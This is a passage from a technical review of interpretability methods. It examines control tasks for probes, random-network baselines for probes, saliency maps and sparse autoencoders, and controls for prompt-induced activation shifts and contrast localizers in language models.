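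They also object to the control task itself. Each word has one fixed tag, which removes ambiguity, so "love" can be a noun or a verb but never both. The tags are random, which removes the patterns that words share. They argue that the resulting task is fairly trivial and unlike language, and that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as anything can.

It is not much of a problem that a lookup table can solve the control task, since the task is supposed to measure memorisation. The task's lack of resemblance to language matters more, because selectivity subtracts accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one. A probe that gets 92.8% of random tags right did not necessarily get 92.8 points of its part-of-speech accuracy by memorising. Selectivity is a useful warning about a probe's capacity, but it does not separate the accuracy due to the probe from the accuracy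 due to the model.

Pimentel and colleagues add that penalising memorisation seems odd, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. But the control task measures the probe's capacity to memorise, whereas the question is what ELMo has learned.

They accept an awkward consequence of their own theory. If every word in every context has its own activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. From a perfect probe we would then learn about English but nothing about the network. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, and they leave defining "easily" to future work. Studying ease of extraction restores much of the reason for restricting probes, since success with a small probe is at least a rough sign that extraction is easy.

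### Removing the context instead of changing the labels

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the real tags and remove information from the activations. A control function c replaces each word's activations with a vector that is the same in every context. The gain is the extra information in the original activations:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, on eleven languages, with fastText word vectors as the control. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. Probes on fastText reduced this to 0.39 bits and probes on BERT to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five languages, reaching at most 8.8%, in Korean. They infer that most words have a fairly predictable part of speech, which makes tagging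 a poor test of whether a model understands context. For labelling grammatical relations, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, but at most 12%.

In the other six languages, the estimated gain for tagging was negative, although the true gain cannot be. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, which left the probes further from the ideal on BERT than on fastText. The limits of real probes therefore affect this method too. In a later variant, *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a probe that receives both the baseline and the activations with one that receives only the baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) relates this comparison to baselines computed from the text.

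Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by writing out the probe's loss:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the ideal predictions for those activations. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has fitted the task closely, so the distinction holds for any imperfect probe. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are practically equivalent ways to choose a probe, but their evidence is weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings per language, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate no better, but that could equally mean that all the criteria are noisy.

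Their derivation also assumes that the random tags are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task each tag depends on the word, and the activations carry information about the word.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that accuracy on a control task depends on the model's weights as well as the probe. They ran the task on GPT-2 and on a network of the same design with random weights. With random weights, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer one.

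Success on the control task therefore depends on both the probe, which has to supply the random tag, and the activations, which have to make the word identifiable. Comparing two probes on the same activations is still sound, because the word is equally identifiable to both. Comparing two layers or two models, as in the ranking of ELMo's layers, is less sound.

Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate classifier, training a prefix (a set of vectors placed before the text) so that GPT-2 itself produced the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it ranked best against the untrained-network baseline, because it scored only 13.1% on random weights, barely more than always guessing the most common tag. The second result is not decisive either, since random weights may have made the prefix harder to train.

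### Measuring the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct tag, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

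In the online version of the code, Alice and Bob train identical probes as they go. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags, about 950 of them, without a probe, at log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits each. Both sides train a probe on those tags and use it to encode the next batch, which brings the total to 0.2%. They retrain, roughly double the total again, and continue until Bob has all 950,000 tags. The description length is

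L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next batch of tags | activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible tags and pᵢ is the probe after i rounds of training. If a rule is simple enough to learn from a few examples, all the later batches are cheap. Random tags stay expensive for longer, because the probe has to learn them word by word.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's large two-layer probe:

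| Activations | Accuracy, real / random tags | Description length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before any context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second code, which explicitly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar lengths.

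Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, so description length ranks it above layer 2, as accuracy does and selectivity does not. But subtracting the real code length from the random one gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, which puts layer 2 ahead, as selectivity does. With either bits or accuracy, the ranking depends on whether one subtracts the control task. Voita and Titov's measure does not require the subtraction, because memorising already makes the code longer.

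### Control labels for positions and sequences

A probe can memorise more than word types. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They took the activations at each token of this reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise.

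They trained a linear probe to predict this label for each of 25 tasks in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random recovering example above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5. The average score was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. However, activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting an activation's position.

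Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two control tasks. In the first, each position has one fixed random label, as each word type does in Hewitt and Liang's version. Control probes scored 0.62 and 0.60 on this task, so they could recover some information about position. In the second, the real labels are shuffled among examples at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but scrambles which questions are labeled as successes. Control probes scored 0.55 and 0.53 on this task. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

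Position therefore does not explain the typical result. The weakest case, Qwen's probe for questions about causes, is less convincing. It scored 0.524, and its selectivity was slightly negative against the first control and 0.042 against the second.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses labels that form a sequence, such as the number of open brackets at each point in a string. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so shuffling the labels individually would destroy the pattern between neighbours. Jiang instead moves the whole list of labels from one string to another. For bracket depth, guessing from position alone scores 24.2%. The control probes stayed within 0.1 points of that, while probes with the real labels reached 100%.

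Shuffling whole sequences, or examples at the same position, shows whether position explains a result, but unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, it does not measure how much the probe can memorise. The test labels are unrelated to the strings or questions the probe saw in training, so even a probe with an enormous memory can only use position. The control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which gives each multiple-choice question about an image one random answer, probably does not measure memorisation either. If no question appears in both training and test, memorised answers do not help and the control score should be close to chance.

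A control task can also detect a probe that relies on how common the labels are. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the answers to simple word tasks in models' activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right word was among the probes' ten best guesses more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected six of these results based on the control task, because a list of the most common answers would do nearly as well.

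*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that its task does not need this check because recognising a token gives a probe no basis for counting the letters in it. The study also uses a single linear layer to limit memorising. The argument works if the test words are new to the probe, but if they also appear in training, the probe could memorise their letter counts, since each word's count is fixed just as its random tag is in a control task.

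### Cues that random labels cannot detect

When a probe does much better on real labels than on a control task it could have memorised, its capacity alone does not explain the difference. Barez and colleagues write that such high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this does not follow, because the real labels may be associated with something else in the text.

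Many English adverbs end in "-ly", for example, and ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so a part-of-speech probe could learn to label such words as adverbs without any information about their role in the sentence. Random tags do not follow spelling, so this shortcut raises accuracy only on the real task and increases selectivity. In the study of reasoning, a probe could likewise beat both controls by recognising easy questions, if the activations for those questions recover the answer more often at every position.

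Jiang found such a cue in another experiment, in which probes had to predict which of two kinds of bracket was the innermost one still open. The current token and the position did not help, but counting the brackets of each kind so far gave the right answer 75.5% of the time, and shuffling the labels would not have exposed this cue.

Jiang instead built a test set that matched the two answers for bracket counts and for the last four tokens, so that neither feature could predict the answer better than chance. On this set, probes on the third of four layers still scored 96% in transformers trained to predict the innermost bracket, but 54% in transformers trained only to predict the depth.

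## Untrained networks: probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. In each of 8,064 voxels, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, without correcting for the number of tests. At their significance level of 0.001, about eight voxels should appear active by chance. They found 16, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. After either of two standard corrections, no voxel was significant, even at a threshold of 0.25.

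In interpretability, a network with random weights can serve the same purpose, because it has learned nothing for an analysis to find. The parallel is imperfect because even random weights give different words different activations, and no correction for multiple tests removes those differences.

### One hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) first repeats the salmon mistake on a version of BERT with random weights. It feeds the network 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review is positive. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level, but correcting for multiple comparisons would remove them. A simple probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance, which is a harder problem.

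The proposed remedy is to rerun the whole analysis on B networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights, then compare their scores with the trained network's. The score can be a probe's accuracy or any other output of the analysis, such as a count of responsive units. The null hypothesis is that the trained network is like one more random draw. The p-value is the Monte Carlo p-value described earlier, with random networks in place of arbitrary contrasts. With 20 random networks, it can be as low as 0.048, but only if the trained network scores higher than all of them.

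The paper applies this test, with B = 100, to three probing tasks. For sentiment, the probes used BERT's activations, averaged within each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks at the 5% level. At each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one. This is probably because the average preserves information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment.

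BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and each probe took 768 inputs but was trained on only 900 sentences, so a modest real advantage could have gone undetected.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. Even those layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag.

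For the third task, the probes used activations from Pythia-160m, an open model with 160 million parameters, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe explains. Here the random networks kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors looked up for each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's late layers scored higher than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores (Z ≈ 25).

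The Z of 25 measures how consistent the gap is, not how large, and the paper describes the improvement as slight. The random layers are also a lenient comparison, because they degrade the location information in the embeddings. A trained last layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat them, even though location would be harder to read from it than from the embeddings, which score 0.45. A researcher who claims that a model builds up a map of the world across its layers should therefore also compare the late layers with the embeddings. The embeddings' score is itself a product of training, and a text-only baseline is needed to measure how much of it reflects only the spelling of the names.

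### What training adds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. A linear probe can already read much of this information from the token embeddings, and it survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with random guessing credits the network's computation with all of it. The quantity of interest is the increment due to training:

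increment = score on the trained network − mean score on the random networks

If random networks already score 95%, the increment from training can be at most five points, however much grammatical information the trained network encodes. To avoid this, the paper suggests using a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens. Jiang's matched test set for brackets is close to such a task.

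The increment also depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising everything, including the embeddings, measures the effect of all the training. Randomising one block of layers measures what that block contributes, and using a partly trained checkpoint as the baseline measures the effect of later training. Randomly rotating the residual stream takes less compute than any of these because it needs no new run of the model, but a linear probe can undo the rotation, so the probe's accuracy would barely change. Rotation is better suited to claims about individual coordinates because it tests whether the model's own axes are more meaningful than arbitrary ones.

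### Several explanations that fit equally well

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or on a missing correction for multiple tests, as with the salmon.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. A linear probe would have this problem with a property that the network encodes in a nonlinear way.
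- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher reports that a probe can decode sentiment as evidence that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and random networks do not help with it. It defines the error of an explanation e as

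L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where the questions include what the network would do if someone changed its activations, and D measures the difference between the two answers. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation of the permitted kind has an equally low error.

More than one circuit can pass the same test. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests each proposed circuit (a subset of the nodes claimed to produce the output) by setting all the other nodes to 0. Node A alone, node B alone, and the two together all reproduce the correct output for every input. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and because the nodes are interchangeable, no general preference for simple explanations can break the tie.

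If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. The remaining explanation is that both matter.

All three circuits could easily outperform the same circuits in a random network, so the baseline would not have revealed the ambiguity. In real networks, this kind of redundancy also means that switching off a set of neurons may not change the model's behaviour, even if the model normally uses those neurons, because other components can compensate.

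### Saliency maps

Researchers studying image classifiers were using random weights as a check years earlier. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered for a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. GradCAM produces a coarser map from gradients at the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

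Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after that learning is removed. In their main test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random values in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

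Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the team randomised.

Results were mixed for two other methods, which both multiply gradients by pixel values. One uses the gradient for the image itself, and the other, integrated gradients, first averages gradients over scaled versions of the image. The outline of a bird was still visible in these maps after several steps of randomisation, because multiplying by the pixel values keeps the image visible whatever the gradient is. The ranking of pixels by absolute importance also stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

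Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. They explained the resemblance using a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform patch of sky and changes at the border of a wing, so the map traces edges with almost any weights. A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map can easily take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

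*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the failures may be due to the images. In the standard digit dataset, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a random network's map may highlight it just as a correct map for a trained network does. The similarity between the maps would then not be evidence for or against the method.

They built tasks in which a correct map for a trained network should differ from a random network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks, and its maps for random networks looked clearly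 different, so it passed the check, as plain gradients did.

This shows that guided backpropagation can be sensitive to what a network has learned. It does not show this for ordinary photographs, where the original test found almost no change. The new evidence also consists of example maps compared by eye, a kind of judgement the original study showed to be unreliable. But the objection applies to language models too, where a trained and a random network can give similar results even under a sound method of analysis if the words of the prompt already reveal the label. This may have happened with sentiment in BERT.

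### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers often use a language model. The model reads the passages that most activate a feature and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The feature's automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

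Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
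- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first step of training
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that even the same word has no consistent representation

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions. Their main score measures how well the same model could classify whether the words marked in a passage matched the feature's real activity. It is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

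In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than those of the large models. That fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers, in which the score separated trained from random networks. On measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations, the trained and random versions were also closer to each other than either was to the control.

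The features themselves were different, and many of those in the random models responded to a single token. One feature in the twelfth layer of a random model was most active on the word "small" in all three of its top examples, and Llama described it as "Adjectives describing size". Such a description could score well because it correctly excludes most other words, but it makes a feature for one word sound like a feature for a concept. A feature that responded only to the word "cruel" could likewise get a description about morality.

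To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took each feature's strongest examples and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each token. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

which is zero for a feature that responds to only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed low. High entropy alone is no sign of quality, since the control had the highest entropy and its descriptions were useless. Only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with good descriptions, and an average over 100 features hides them.

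An autoencoder may find features in a random network because the input already has the structure that autoencoders look for. Suppose a token's vector x is a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Another possible reason is that random layers themselves make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in small simulations and left open which one matters more in transformers.

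They conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned concepts. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing beyond what random transformers contain, and their entropy results suggest the opposite. Random weights with the same variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the original untrained weights did, especially in the larger models, so the strength of an "untrained" baseline depends on how its weights are chosen.

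### Autoencoders with random parts

A random transformer tests whether a score depends on what the language model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead, to test whether the score depends on what the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the active directions together to reconstruct the activations:

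z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

The team compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines. The frozen decoder gives every feature a fixed random direction. The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine when a feature is active, so training can adjust only the feature's threshold and direction. The soft-frozen decoder allows each direction to change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

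They trained each version on 500 million tokens, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. These are the results for one popular design, BatchTopK, averaged over three runs:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with the best feature | Probing with the best five features | Causal editing |
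|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five features most responsive to a concept, such as positive sentiment. Automated interpretability is also measured here as accuracy on a test, and guessing gives 0.50 on both measures. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

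Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from two different baselines, and no single baseline does well on every measure. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one feature and in 20 of 30 for editing.

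The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction unrelated to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit still allows substantial learning. The team calculates that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any particular true feature. That rules out a close match, but a partial match may be enough to name a feature or edit with it. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to an unrelated direction, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

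The baseline for the editing scores is the score of an edit that does nothing. In this test, a researcher replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping that the model will place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others, so it scores about 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder in the table scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

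In a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one failed baseline that explained none of the variance still scored 0.49. Similar scores in those layers therefore mainly show that none of the autoencoders could edit the model much.

The case against relying on reconstruction is stronger because it comes from an experiment in which the true directions were known. The team made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time, drawn from a set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of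 the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

The probing results also suggest a risk in searching for a feature by its response to a contrast. The frozen encoder's best single feature reached 0.64 even though random weights determined what it responded to. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will track almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches an autoencoder for its most "moral" feature can run the same search on one with a frozen encoder and compare the two top features on new prompts.

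## Irrelevant prompts and contrast localizers

Random networks show what an analysis can find in an untrained model, but not how a trained model responds to differences that should not matter. Two studies from 2026 measured how far irrelevant text moves a trained model's activations. Other researchers identified the units that respond most to a contrast, removed them, and checked whether the model got worse at the corresponding task.

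### Changing the question

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images under two different questions, A and B. One dataset had 1,920 short stories, which a model might read once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input after every layer, and calculated

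change = ‖X_B − X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖²

X_A and X_B contain the activations for all the stories under each question, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A change of 0.25 means the typical shift is half as long as the activation vector.

They tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) and three models of similar size that also accept images. When the question switched between two attributes, such as topic and emotion, the change was 0.0001 to 0.01 in the early layers and 0.1 to 1 in the last layers. Near the output, the activation vector therefore shifted by between a third of its length and its full length.

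The team compared six kinds of question pairs:

| Change in activations | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Largest | What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? |
| Intermediate | What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? |
| Intermediate | What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? |
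| Intermediate | Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? |
| Smallest | Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? |

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a model represents the task of judging emotion. Using the question about France as the control would give a bigger response than the question about topic, but much of the increase would have nothing to do with emotion.

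The question about France is irrelevant to the story, but it changes the model's upcoming answer from an emotion to "Paris". A large change at the last token, where the model produces its answer, is therefore unsurprising. Only question A was irrelevant, so the study has no pair of irrelevant questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is 2+2?", which would be closer to an arbitrary contrast. The measure also sums over all coordinates, so it doesn't show how many units changed.

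Cheng and Kriegeskorte also examined the form of the change by fitting increasingly flexible maps from the activations under A to those under B. The simplest map adds one fixed vector to every story's activations, as steering does. For all six kinds of pairs, this vector explained more of the change than any later refinement added. A single direction can therefore capture much of the difference between two sets of prompts even when one of the questions is irrelevant, so finding such a direction is weak evidence that the model represents a particular concept.

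### Replacing examples with random text

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in front of a question. It usually helps but sometimes lowers accuracy, and one explanation is that the examples push the model's activations away from the right answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this explanation on 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The measure was

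shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁)

where h₀ and h₁ are the activation vectors at the answer position without and with the examples. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The examples made the prompts five to eight times longer, which could move the activations regardless of what the examples said. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random tokens of the same total length, measured the shift again, and subtracted it from the original shift to get the "content delta". These are the results for five of the models on a task of sorting 204 Ukrainian news items by topic:

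| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content delta | Effect of examples on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | +23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | +47.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | +37.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 |

Across the 12 models, random text produced 11% to 79% of the shift that the examples produced. The share was above 40% in only three models, although the paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 79%.

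Ovcharov reports that the raw shift barely predicted the benefit of examples (r = 0.20 over the ten models with usable answers), whereas the content delta predicted it fairly well (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.043). Ovcharov concludes that the control reverses the result, but the raw correlation was already positive, so it didn't support the idea that bigger shifts do more harm. The comparison also uses an ordinary correlation for the raw shift and a rank correlation for the content delta. In the paper's table, the rank correlation for the raw shift is about 0.41.

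The rise from 0.41 to 0.65 comes entirely from Llama 3.3 70B. The other nine models are in the same order by raw shift as by content delta, and among them the correlation with the benefit is 0.51 either way. The control does change the interpretation of Llama's raw shift, which was almost the same as Qwen3 8B's, because random text alone accounted for most of it. That is a good reason to run the control, but one model can't establish a general relation between content and benefit.

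Llama's accuracy was 55.9% with examples in the prompt and 58.3% without them. It rose to 59.3% when Ovcharov kept the examples but blocked the model's attention to them. The examples therefore seem to have hurt this model slightly, though the one-point difference between blocking and omitting them amounts to two news items. Ovcharov also ran Llama at reduced numerical precision, which may have contributed.

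Subtracting one shift from the other also ignores their directions, because each is measured as a cosine distance. If examples and random text moved the activations equally far in different directions, the content delta would be zero even if content had a large effect. Comparing the run with examples directly to the run with random text would avoid this. Random tokens also lack grammar and are hard to predict, so they differ from real examples in more than meaning. Ovcharov suggests shuffled examples and examples with wrong labels as finer controls.

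### Contrast localizers

Kryvosheieva and colleagues borrowed their approach, called a contrast localizer, from brain imaging. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) had already applied it to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They compared 240 12-word sentences with 240 strings of 12 non-words, as neuroscientists do to find the brain's language areas, and kept the residual-stream coordinates with the highest t-statistics. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of these units (4,096 in each of 32 layers), so the top 1% is 1,310.

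The researchers chose what percentage of units to select, so the number 1,310 is not a finding. A contrast between kitchens and gardens, or between two random halves of the same sentences, would also select 1,310 units. Evidence for a "language network" has to come from what the selected units do in further tests.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, on new prompts, the selected units responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic, computer code or random characters with the same number of tokens, while randomly chosen units responded in a different pattern. This is some evidence of specificity. The team then removed units from ten models by setting them to zero. Removing the top 0.125%, or about 160 units in Llama-3-8B, lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. When asked to continue "The quick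 brown fox", models produced gibberish with the top 1% removed but still gave the usual ending with a random 1% removed.

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but they may not matter for language in particular. A person with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a model without its language units fails at every task posed in words because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, it can't understand the input. The failures may therefore come from losing the outlier units mentioned earlier, which would harm any ability.

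The chosen percentage also affects how convincing a removal experiment looks. Besides the top 1% of their grammar units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried removing 0.5% and 5%:

| Share of units removed | Drop in grammar accuracy, selected units (points) | Drop, random units (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The selected units do more than five times as much damage as random ones at 0.5%, but random units do nearly as much damage at 5%, so the experiment at 5% is weak evidence about the selected units.

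Every list has the same length, so the useful information is which units it contains. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made separate lists for 67 grammatical phenomena, which let them use each contrast as a baseline for the others. The overlap between two lists ranged from 0.05% to 86%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, which is a real result about grammar.

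The same comparison also shows that some units are not specific to one phenomenon. No unit was on all 67 lists, but one unit in the Gemma model was on 52. If the lists were unrelated, a unit would be on fewer than one list on average. The Gemma unit may respond to grammatical errors in general, or to something broader, such as how unexpected a sentence is. A researcher who had tested only one phenomenon could easily have named the unit after that phenomenon.

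### Theory of mind and mathematics

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, including when the belief is false. Neuroscientists' localizer for it compares stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph or map. Another localizer, for brain regions that become more active as a problem gets harder, can compare difficult arithmetic to easy arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried both localizers on ten models and found signs of specialised units for theory of mind in four models and for mathematics in three.

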